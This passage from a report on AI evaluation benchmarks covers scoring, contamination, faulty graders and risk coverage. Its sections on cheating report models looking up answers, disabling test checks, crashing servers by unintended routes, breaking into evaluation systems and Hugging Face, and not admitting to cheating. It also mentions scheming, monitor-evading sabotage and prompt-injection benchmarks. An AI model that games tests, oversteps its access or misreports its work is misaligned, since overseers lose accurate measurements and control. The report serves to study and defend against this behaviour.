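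CAISI partly corrects for missing tasks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task, using the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is then

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model should succeed at a task 73% of the time if its ability is 1 above the task's difficulty, and 27% of the time if it is 1 below. A model that has attempted only hard tasks can therefore get a fair estimate of its ability despite a low raw score. CAISI used this method to estimate from a subset of the challenges that DeepSeek V4 would score 32% on the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond.

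However, the formula assumes that a stronger model is more likely to succeed on every task. The results for gpt-oss and Opus 4 don't fit this assumption well, since each did better than the other on one of the two hacking benchmarks. Estimating a model's results on missing tasks is safer when those tasks resemble the ones it attempted. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on only one of the benchmarks behind their combined cyber score, its score had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

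### Refusals

A model that refuses a question usually gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. If it refuses a fraction $r$ of the questions and gets a fraction $a$ of the others right, its raw score is

$$s=(1-r)a.$$

When refusals are scored as wrong answers, a model that refuses 35% of a test and answers 70% of the rest correctly scores 45.5%. It would rank below a less knowledgeable model that answered every question and got half of them right.

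SecureBio ran into this problem when it compared GPT-5.5 with other models. One of its tests resembles VCT but focuses on pathogens that could be especially dangerous if misused. Run without OpenAI's biological content filter, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. GPT-5.4 refused 35% and Opus 4 refused more than 90%, yet both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

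SecureBio calls a score that leaves out refused questions "refusal-corrected". This correction can overstate a model's ability, because models do not refuse at random. Opus 4 answered fewer than one question in ten, and if those were mostly the less hazardous ones, its score may be a poor guide to how it would do on the rest of the test. For a set of agent tasks called ABC-Bench, SecureBio reports results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out.

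What counts as a refusal is not always clear. GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then suggested a supposedly safer alternative that solved part of the original problem. In one task about biological design tools, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. An evaluator who excluded those runs would have missed the help the model gave.

The raw score better shows what ordinary users can get from a model. To measure what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards, evaluators need unrestricted versions, which few outsiders can access. UK AISI and CAISI had such versions of the American models when they assessed Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. If they had compared it with the public versions, which might have refused, Kimi K3 could have looked closer to its rivals than it was.

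### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers could allow for many of these differences if they knew about them. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation. A report should specify, for example, the exact model version, any active safeguards, and the number of runs.

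Some of these details could help an attacker, so STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. STREAM rates the quality of the report, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. For most benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Disagreements were then settled as a group, and the companies were invited to object.

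By one count, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one report or another, and eight of those were fully met, but the good practices were spread across different reports. OpenAI's account of LAB-Bench's protocol questions at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23 to the same standard, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

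A reader of OpenAI's report could miss o3's improvement over the older o1 on VCT, because both scored 59% in the format OpenAI used, which has a single correct choice. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder, all-or-nothing format that it recommends, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI said which format it had used but did not explain how much that could affect the result. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

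The format also affects comparisons with people. The virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the harder version and o3's 59% from the easier one, so comparing them would greatly exaggerate the model's lead. Google DeepMind also used the easier format for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores.

The three analysts had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They looked at only three reports, chosen from companies that already disclosed more than most, so their results are a poor guide to the industry as a whole. The results do show that even these companies left out details that readers needed.

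### Which savings survive repeated checks

The International Network's guidance lists many checks for anyone who borrows a benchmark. They should read some of the questions, consider whether the difficulty suits their purpose, find out whether models may have seen the answers, and compare automatic marks with human judgments on a sample. One organisation can do some of these checks for everyone, because an error in the answer key affects every user. Each user still has to decide whether the test measures what they need to know.

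Other checks depend on the model and the company hosting it. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short and one ignored the requested level of reasoning, so three settings performed the same. Hosts tended to make more mistakes with new models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test. Epoch AI describes the usual remedy, reproducing a known score, as laborious and costly.

Suppose each organisation spends an extra $q$ on checks that it would not need for a test it had written itself. The saving becomes

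$$(n-1)C-n(c+q).$$

This formula does not include the cost of finding good prompts, running long attempts and dealing with refusals. An organisation would have to pay that cost for each new model even if it had written its own test.

In the earlier example with five organisations, extra checks costing each organisation $20,000 would reduce the saving from $750,000 to $650,000. If each organisation also tests four models a year, at $30,000 per model for elicitation and running costs, that adds $600,000 with or without sharing. Sharing would then cut the first year's total from $1.6 million to $950,000, or by about 41%. In the second year, with the test already built, sharing would save little except maintenance costs.

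To reduce those yearly costs, organisations would have to use each other's results as well as each other's tests. They can do this safely only if they know which settings produced the results and can accept them. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants to compare two companies' models still has to run both, as CAISI did with the seven models it compared.

The same condition applies to RE-Bench's human baseline. METR's experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. METR measured 0.51 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks fairly close to the experts, while Anthropic measured 0.21, which looks far behind. Because the two sets of scores were not comparable, Anthropic could not safely use METR's human average. It would have needed experts to attempt the tasks again in its own setup.

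## How leaked answers and faulty code spread with a shared test

Evaluators who set up a test differently get different scores. A fault in the test itself can be harder to notice because it shifts everyone's scores in the same direction, and the agreement makes the result look reliable. Repeating the test won't expose a mistake in code that every evaluator uses.

Suppose one test in five has a serious fault. If five organisations each write their own test and the faults are independent, the chance that all five are faulty is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If they share a single test, the chance is 1 in 5. Sharing also raises the chance that nobody has a faulty test, from 33% to 80%. But if the shared test is faulty, nobody has a sound result that could reveal the problem.

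### Leaks, exposed solutions and bad scoring

A test is contaminated when a model has seen the answers in its training data or can look them up during the test. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, traced some coding agents' strong results on security tasks to published fixes the models remembered and material left in their workspaces. CAISI's *Background*, which introduces its 2025 review of cheating, reports that Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

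A test environment can also expose the solution to an agent that has no internet connection. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to repair old bugs, and some found information about later versions of the code in the project's version history. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write efficient code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

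Even if the answers are secure, the scoring rule may accept the wrong behaviour. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in the task setup of seven and in the scoring of seven. One of the ten, τ-bench, simulates customer service and includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. The scoring software counts an empty reply to these requests as correct, so an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

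Faults can also lower scores. Limits on how often agents could contact a website made some tasks in WebArena, a test of web browsing, impossible to finish. Bulanek (2026) reports in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* that the scoring software for the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench sometimes returned an error, which was counted as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a security-testing company with an interest in higher scores, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

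A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that a model really solves, $a$ the chance that it passes a task it has not solved, and $b$ the chance that it fails a task it has solved. Its expected score is

$$s=p(1-b)+(1-p)a.$$

Suppose a faulty test passes a model on 10% of the tasks it hasn't solved and fails it on 5% of the tasks it has. A model that really solves 20% of the tasks then scores 27%, and one that solves 90% scores 86.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 percentage points to 59.5. In practice, the rate of false passes varies between models because some are better at finding shortcuts or more likely to use them, so a fault can also change the ranking.

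Whether an error raises or lowers a score matters for safety. On a dangerous capability evaluation, an inflated score can cause a false alarm, which wastes effort but is relatively safe, while a score that is too low can lead every user of the test to miss a real danger. On tests such as MASK, which a model passes by behaving well, an inflated score is the more dangerous error.

### CAISI's review of its own records

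In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who summarised the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how it works in practice. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. CAISI's instructions for Cybench, for example, did not forbid models from looking up the answers.

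CAISI had too many records to read by hand, so it had three AI models review each one. The models received a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the original score, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. They had also corrected early versions of the system, which raised many false alarms on hacking challenges until CAISI supplied the intended solutions. These checks could remove false alarms but not recover cases the AI reviewers had missed, so the rates are lower bounds.

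| Benchmark | How models cheated | Minimum share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

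The averages combine models with very different rates. Of the five models tested on SWE-bench Verified, only o4-mini gamed the tests, in five of the 498 tasks it attempted (1%). On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by looking up answers, and GPT-5 did so more often. A low average across older models may therefore poorly predict the next model's rate.

On CVE-Bench, by contrast, CAISI examined 15 tasks and found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in a few of them, which points to faults in the tasks rather than the habits of one model. Claude Opus 4, one of these models, led GPT-5 on CVE-Bench by only 1.1 percentage points in CAISI's comparison of seven models. A few runs that exploited loopholes could account for that lead, unless CAISI had already removed them.

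Failed attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, but none of the guesses worked.

CAISI also found that agents had taken a Cybench answer from a configuration file they could open during the test. It does not report how many runs this affected, and its 0.3% figure covers only internet searches. The leak may have come from shared code, since CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, but this alone does not prove it.

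CAISI does not say where the file came from, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the shared code caused the leak. It could have, because the Inspect Evals copy of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark transfers some source files to the agent's machine during a run. But that copy's published list of changes, which begins in February 2026, after CAISI's review, includes no repair for a leaked answer. CAISI may have introduced the fault itself, in which case other users never had it.

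The public copy has a more certain weakness. Its default sandbox gives the agent unrestricted internet access, and many Cybench challenges have walkthroughs online, so the agent could look up the answers. Users must acknowledge the security risk before running it, and they can choose another sandbox that limits which sites the agent can reach.

### Cheating in 2026

In 2026, some results depended on how evaluators counted cheating. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, tried to get into UK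 AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI therefore has people review the records behind every capability result it publishes. They have to repeat this work for each new model, because it may find a loophole that earlier models missed, even in a test that everyone considered sound.

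### Repairing everyone's copy

With common code, one person who finds a fault can also repair the test for everyone else. CVE-Bench, for example, asks agents to attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang say they found one fault after becoming suspicious that an agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it was contacting the server directly. The developers changed the server so that it accepted traffic only from the application, which affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

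A more serious fault affected nine tasks that involved attacking a database. The scoring software checked the database's log for a certain command, but a command can appear there without running. Agents now have to extract specific data to pass. This change lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues describe this drop, rounded to 33%, as absolute, meaning in percentage points. It can't refer to the score on the whole benchmark, because the nine tasks make up only 22.5% of the 40. If it refers to the score on the nine tasks, the overall score would have fallen by at most about seven points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison.

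Some testers moved to the repaired version sooner than others. CAISI was already working to adopt it in late 2025. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents that improve themselves, used version 2.1.0 because of the faults in the original. Yet OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on version 1.0 in April 2026 and used the same version again for GPT-5.6. Both times it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble adapting the test to its infrastructure.

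OpenAI does not say why it kept the old version or whether it fixed the faults itself. If it did not, its scores were probably too high. Inflated scores would have done little harm in these two cases, because OpenAI already treated both models as highly capable at hacking and applied the corresponding safeguards.

Pinned versions protect users from unannounced changes, but they can also delay repairs. A correction to an outside test reaches users of the Inspect Evals register only after someone updates the pointer. Inspect Evals then reruns its checks and asks the test's listed maintainers to look at the change.

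OpenAI's experience suggests that the main obstacle is adapting a benchmark to a company's own systems, rather than updating a pin. The company may have to repeat part of that adaptation for each new version. Users of a shared copy have less to do. In April 2026, for instance, the maintainers of Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* fixed a fault that had made the software test the wrong piece of attack code, and anyone who installed the new version got the fix.

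A repair also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should patch benchmarks as they patch open-source software, and that evaluators need to rerun only the tasks that changed. For the two main repairs to CVE-Bench, that would mean rerunning at most 12 of the 40 tasks.

Some fixes introduce new errors. Blocking the internet stops a model from looking up answers, but it also stops the model from reading manuals and installing tools, as a real attacker would. CAISI now plans to run its coding tests offline but let models install software and visit approved sites during its hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The CyberGym copy in Inspect Evals blocks the internet completely, so a model that needs a tool outside the standard set may score too low.

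Evaluators have also begun to share methods for finding faults. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators on how to search test records. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool for these searches. If one evaluator finds a new way of cheating, others can use the tool to look for it in their own records.

### What private variants fix

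The usual remedy for contamination is a held-out test, whose tasks stay private. OpenAI uses two in biology. One has 60 unpublished questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that are not available online. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to either.

Even when a test is private, the score can depend on how refusals are counted. On the 60-question test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. The expert baseline of 80%, which OpenAI uses as a warning threshold, lies between the two.

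Keeping tasks private also doesn't fix faulty code carried over from the public version. CAISI's internal CVE-Bench combines some of the public tasks with private ones, yet it had by far the highest rate of successful cheating in the review. Models could cheat without knowing any answers because the scoring software checked whether the server had crashed, but not how it had crashed. CAISI does not say whether the loopholes were in the public tasks, the private ones or both.

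An internal test can also have public answers. OpenAI selected the 63 challenges in its internal hacking test from public sources. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the test, but it may have seen solutions to the challenges in training, even though outsiders don't know which ones OpenAI chose.

Private variants are harder to repair because outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or report faults, and the owner has to transfer each public correction by hand. SWE-bench, by contrast, publishes the records of runs submitted to its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could see later changes in a project's history, other people could check which results this had affected.

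Developers can reduce contamination without making a whole test private. *LiveCVEBench*, from HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology, keeps adding vulnerabilities that became public after the models' training data ended. This prevents memorisation, but a model with internet access might still find the fix online. CVE-Bench now generates new secret strings when a test starts, so a memorised string is useless, although a model that has memorised the attack method still has an advantage.

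Hiding the solutions can make cheating harder to detect. CAISI's AI reviewers were much better at recognising cheating when they could see how a task was supposed to be solved. CAISI suggests that developers keep solutions off the open web but give them to evaluators on request.

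## Which risks the common suites leave out

Fixing a benchmark or keeping its answers private does nothing about risks that no benchmark tests. Three groups of researchers have searched collections of benchmarks for these untested risks. Their collections differ too much for the results to be simply combined, and none of the groups set out to audit the suites that evaluators use most often to test for dangerous capabilities.

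### Six popular benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared popular benchmarks with the EU code of practice, which lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. From public documentation, they listed 23 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and kept five: MMLU, the bias test BBQ, the reasoning tests Big-Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA, and TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common misconceptions. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by experts, to see whether a newer test would cover more of the list.

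The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, so the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them into categories, with some questions able to fall into several. Before that, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions for comparison. The model's labels agreed well with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

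| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---:|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

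These low numbers are weaker evidence about dangerous capability testing than they seem, because the pool did not include WMDP, Cybench or RE-Bench. SecureBio's tests were among the 23 that companies used, but Prandi and colleagues left them out of the final six. Adding the longer version of WMDP would have raised the weapons count from 17 to up to 1,949 and the hacking count from 31 to up to 2,256.

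The zero for AI research also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude coding benchmarks, which they considered measures of technical performance with little direct bearing on safety. That decision removed SWE-bench, even though Anthropic and OpenAI were using a version of it in 2025 as evidence about AI research.

Counting questions also favours exams over longer tasks. MMLU contributes 115,700 questions to a pool of nearly 195,000, while RE-Bench would have added only seven items, each of which takes a human expert a working day. Evaluators normally score only about 14,000 MMLU questions. The larger figure matches the full download, which is mostly training material.

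The check against human labels can't confirm the small counts either. If Gemini's total of 17 weapons questions is right, the expected number in a sample of 597 is

$$597 \times \frac{17}{194{,}955} \approx 0.05.$$

The sample therefore probably contained no weapons questions, so good agreement on the other questions doesn't show that Gemini can identify one. MMLU has whole subjects on virology and computer security, so a more generous reader might have found more relevant questions. The zeros for AI research and escape from human control are more believable, since nobody designed any of the six benchmarks to test either.

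The audit establishes that a company cannot substitute its results on familiar general benchmarks for dangerous capability evaluations. The researchers also conclude, more broadly, that current public benchmarks are insufficient on their own for showing compliance with the EU code. They may well be right, but the audit can't prove it because it covered only six benchmarks and left out WMDP and Cybench, which are also public.

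### What designers say they left out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers many more benchmarks, including WMDP and Cybench but not RE-Bench. The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming", then read the results in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked the work.

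Only 72 of the 210 (34%) explicitly stated which risks they did not cover. WMDP appears to have received partial credit, even though its designers warned against relying on it alone.

This percentage measures how well designers document their tests, rather than how much the tests cover. Designers can perfectly document the limits of a narrow benchmark. But documentation matters more when people share tests, because the person running a test often didn't decide what to leave out. If designers say that their test of attempts to bypass safeguards covers only single messages, a later user knows to find another test for manipulation over a long conversation.

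The researchers also sorted the benchmarks by how much their designers knew in advance about the problems they were looking for. Of these benchmarks, 170 tested for a known problem with known triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new versions of a known problem, for example by generating fresh attacks automatically. Five covered problems familiar elsewhere in machine learning but often overlooked by safety testers, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two were likely to reveal a problem nobody had anticipated.

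The sample was neither random nor complete, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements. But the imbalance is too large for a few disputed classifications to reverse.

A list of covered risks also leaves out how often each one arises. The researchers illustrate this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

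$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. Such requests made up 5.93% and 0.79% of a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model did not refuse gives an estimated exposure of about 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence, a nearly tenfold difference despite similar refusal rates. (The paper's main table swaps the two categories, but its appendix lists them correctly.) The calculation leaves out severity, which matters more for rare catastrophes, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm.

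The refusal rates in this example come from AIR-Bench, one of the collections that the Future of Life Institute uses to grade companies. Its designers built a list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three earlier benchmarks against it. The most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the list's detailed categories. Few benchmark designers compare their coverage with earlier work this carefully. But AIR-Bench gives the model one message at a time, so it too would miss manipulation that builds up gradually.

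### Forty tests of agent behaviour

A model that acts as an agent brings further risks, because it can delete files or send money as well as write text. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They excluded tests that measure only an agent's capability, and the 40 do not include WMDP, Cybench or RE-Bench. They counted how many benchmarks treat each of ten risks as a main subject, and some benchmarks have more than one.

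| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---:|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Exposure of private data | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
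| Lack of robustness | 0 |

An agent lacks robustness if it behaves safely when a user words a request one way but not another, or if one small mistake sets off a series of larger ones. Seven benchmarks touch on this without making it their main purpose. One of them, ST-WebAgentBench, tests robustness as one of six aspects of safety, so a different reviewer might have entered a one in the table instead of a zero. The lead author made the initial classifications alone and used AI models only to flag entries for another look.

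The larger numbers can also be misleading. Six of the seven memory benchmarks specialise in the subject, and all six test attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to retrieve later. None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions through routine summarising, which can happen without an attacker. When an agent has worked for a long time, its software may summarise the earlier conversation to save space. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may then do something destructive. Li, Fung and colleagues cite real incidents of this.

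Gaps would matter less if models that were safe in one respect tended to be safe in others. The researchers looked for such a pattern by running 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, hidden instructions (two benchmarks) and the pursuit of goals in unacceptable ways. They compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $m$ is the number of rankings, $n$ is the number of models, and $S$ measures how far the models' rank totals spread around their average. (The formula needs a small correction for ties.) If all the rankings agree, $W$ is 1. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average. The result was 0.10, so there was no sign of agreement.

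The value of 0.10 exaggerates how much evidence there is, because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on one of the benchmarks, which therefore barely ranked them. But some of the individual reversals are too large to dismiss. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, Grok 4.20 had the worst score, 0.74, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06. The order reversed on AgentDojo, where hidden instructions succeeded against Grok 4.20 in 40% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in all of them, so an evaluator who knew only the AgentHarm results would have misjudged which model did worse.

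### A covered topic can still have the wrong test

In the grid from the start of this report, a missing topic is an empty row, and someone has to write a first test for it. A row can also contain several results and still leave the important question unanswered, because they all come from an unsuitable kind of test. In that case, adding another hundred questions in the same format won't help.

Few benchmark questions test whether a model can manipulate people. Prandi and colleagues counted 171,846 questions, of which only 642 concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Harmful manipulation still looks like the best-covered of the EU code's four main risks, with an estimated 88.2% of questions bearing on it, because they count questions about false statements and social bias as relevant. A model could answer every factual question correctly and still be very good at talking someone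 into a harmful decision.

The same audit includes 813 questions on whether a model's goals conflict with human intentions or values. Most come from philosophy exams in MMLU. They test whether a model knows what an ethical theory implies, but not whether it would follow that theory when it can act, for example when it has access to a bank account.

Even when a test measures what an agent does, the result can depend heavily on details. In one agent benchmark for scheming, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In another benchmark, attackers partly succeeded in taking over a web agent in up to 86% of cases, but the agent was often too incompetent to finish what the attacker wanted. A more capable agent with the same weakness would do more damage, so a reassuring result might not hold for the next model.

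Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous capabilities. Extending an artificial-looking test to a new topic would fill a gap in coverage, but models could still recognise it as a test.

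### Written biology tests and the laboratory

Of the many biology tests, the three that companies most often share (VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP) are all written. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested what people could do in a real laboratory. In this randomised trial of 153 novices, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not, since the two groups might differ in skill or motivation.

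In written work, o3 had beaten nearly all the virologists who took VCT, and a leading model had greatly helped non-experts in the protocol study mentioned earlier. If this success carried over directly to the laboratory, the novices with AI help should have had a clear advantage in the trial. The trial is therefore good evidence against treating a high score on a written test as a measure of what a beginner could accomplish.

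It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all, because a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. Suppose that the researchers split the participants evenly, with about 76 in each group, and that AI help doubles the completion rate from 10% to 20%. These rates are invented for the illustration. The standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{76}+\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{76}} \approx 0.057.$$

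A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Here that would be more than 11 percentage points, but the true difference is only ten, so the trial would miss this doubling more than half the time.

The result also applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. Trained biologists might gain more, and newer models, which score much higher on VCT, might be more useful to both groups.

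VCT could still be useful even if no model of 2025 helped beginners much. Models that score higher on it might also give more practical help, which would make it a cheap way to choose models for laboratory trials. Checking this would require trials with weaker and stronger models, to see whether people using the higher-scoring ones got further. A single trial that found no clear benefit can neither confirm nor rule out such a relationship.

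Companies had to make decisions before they had this evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial makes that danger look less immediate for the models and people it covered, but it doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be careful, since they were facing a possible catastrophe. Hong and colleagues published their results only in February 2026, months after the models they tested were new, whereas a written test can produce a score before release.

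### Does sharing cause the gaps?

Sharing benchmarks could cause gaps by drawing evaluators towards the same tests and away from others that already exist. The agent review offers some support for this. Its 40 benchmarks include RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can sabotage its work without a monitor noticing. Both came out in 2025, but the six familiar benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined that year had no questions on self-replication or evading oversight.

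This resembles the earlier finding that machine-learning researchers created datasets for their own tasks but used borrowed ones more often. The evidence is only suggestive, because RepliBench and SHADE-Arena were new at the time and companies had little chance to adopt them, and the six benchmarks were general tests that nobody would expect to include self-replication.

There is stronger evidence that some gaps would exist without shared suites. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, the designers of the 40 agent benchmarks worked largely independently and chose different measures and assumptions about attackers. Yet 34 of the benchmarks run in a sandbox, 26 give agents only a limited set of tools, and by the reviewers' count none is mainly about robustness. Similarly, 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) in the larger review use isolated exchanges with a model. These designers were creating new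 tests, so the convenience of running an existing one cannot explain why they left out the same things.

The common suites leave out some risks partly because those risks are hard to test. A laboratory trial takes far more work than a set of multiple-choice questions, and a developer may replace an agent before a months-long test of it is finished. Evaluators would have good reason to avoid such tests even if there were no public benchmarks.

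But not every neglected risk is hard to test. To check robustness, Li, Fung and colleagues suggest rewording each test case at least five times and seeing whether the agent behaves consistently. This makes a benchmark several times more expensive to run, but an evaluator could do it with an existing benchmark and would need no laboratory or secret information. Habit may better explain why robustness is neglected. Twelve of the 40 benchmarks use the success rate of attacks, or a close variant, as their main measure. Researchers who learn to think of safety as resistance to attacks will tend to write tests of attacks, whether or not they share code.

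Private and expert-led tests provide another way to compare these explanations. If shared suites were the main cause of gaps, organisations with the money and staff to write their own tests should have fewer. They do in one respect, because large developers and government institutes supplement the public suites with human trials, expert attempts to extract dangerous help and simulated network attacks, all of which a count of public benchmarks would miss.

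Most of these examples add better kinds of test in biology and hacking, which already had well-known suites, and do less for missing topics. OpenAI writes many of its own tests, so it had the means to look beyond the public suites, yet its entry for manipulation in the *AI Safety Index* was blank. It may have considered the risk less urgent, found it harder to measure, or tested it without publishing the results.

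Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that METR, Apollo and others carry out specialised tests, often in confidence, but argue that these tests do not fill the gap in public accountability. They are right, but a confidential test can still lead a company to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. A public audit may therefore overstate how many risks nobody has examined, while being right about how few of them an outsider can check.

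The evidence suggests that difficulty and habit create many of the gaps, and that sharing helps preserve them by making tests for neighbouring risks easier to run. The audits can't show how large this effect is, because none of them tracked evaluators' choices as shared suites spread. A better study would record which risks each organisation tested before and after it adopted a registry such as Inspect Evals, and compare the changes with those at organisations that didn't adopt one. Even that comparison could mislead, because the groups that rely most on ready-made tests tend to have the least money and might have covered few risks anyway.

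## What happens when a common benchmark saturates

A benchmark can also stop revealing a risk that it used to cover. A benchmark saturates when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, saturated about 18 months after its release in August 2024.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved every challenge it was given in all ten attempts at each. A chart in the card also shows the scores of three earlier Claude models on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The table compares these results with older ones.

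| Model | Score | Tester | Challenges |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | Stanford | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% | CAISI | 40 |
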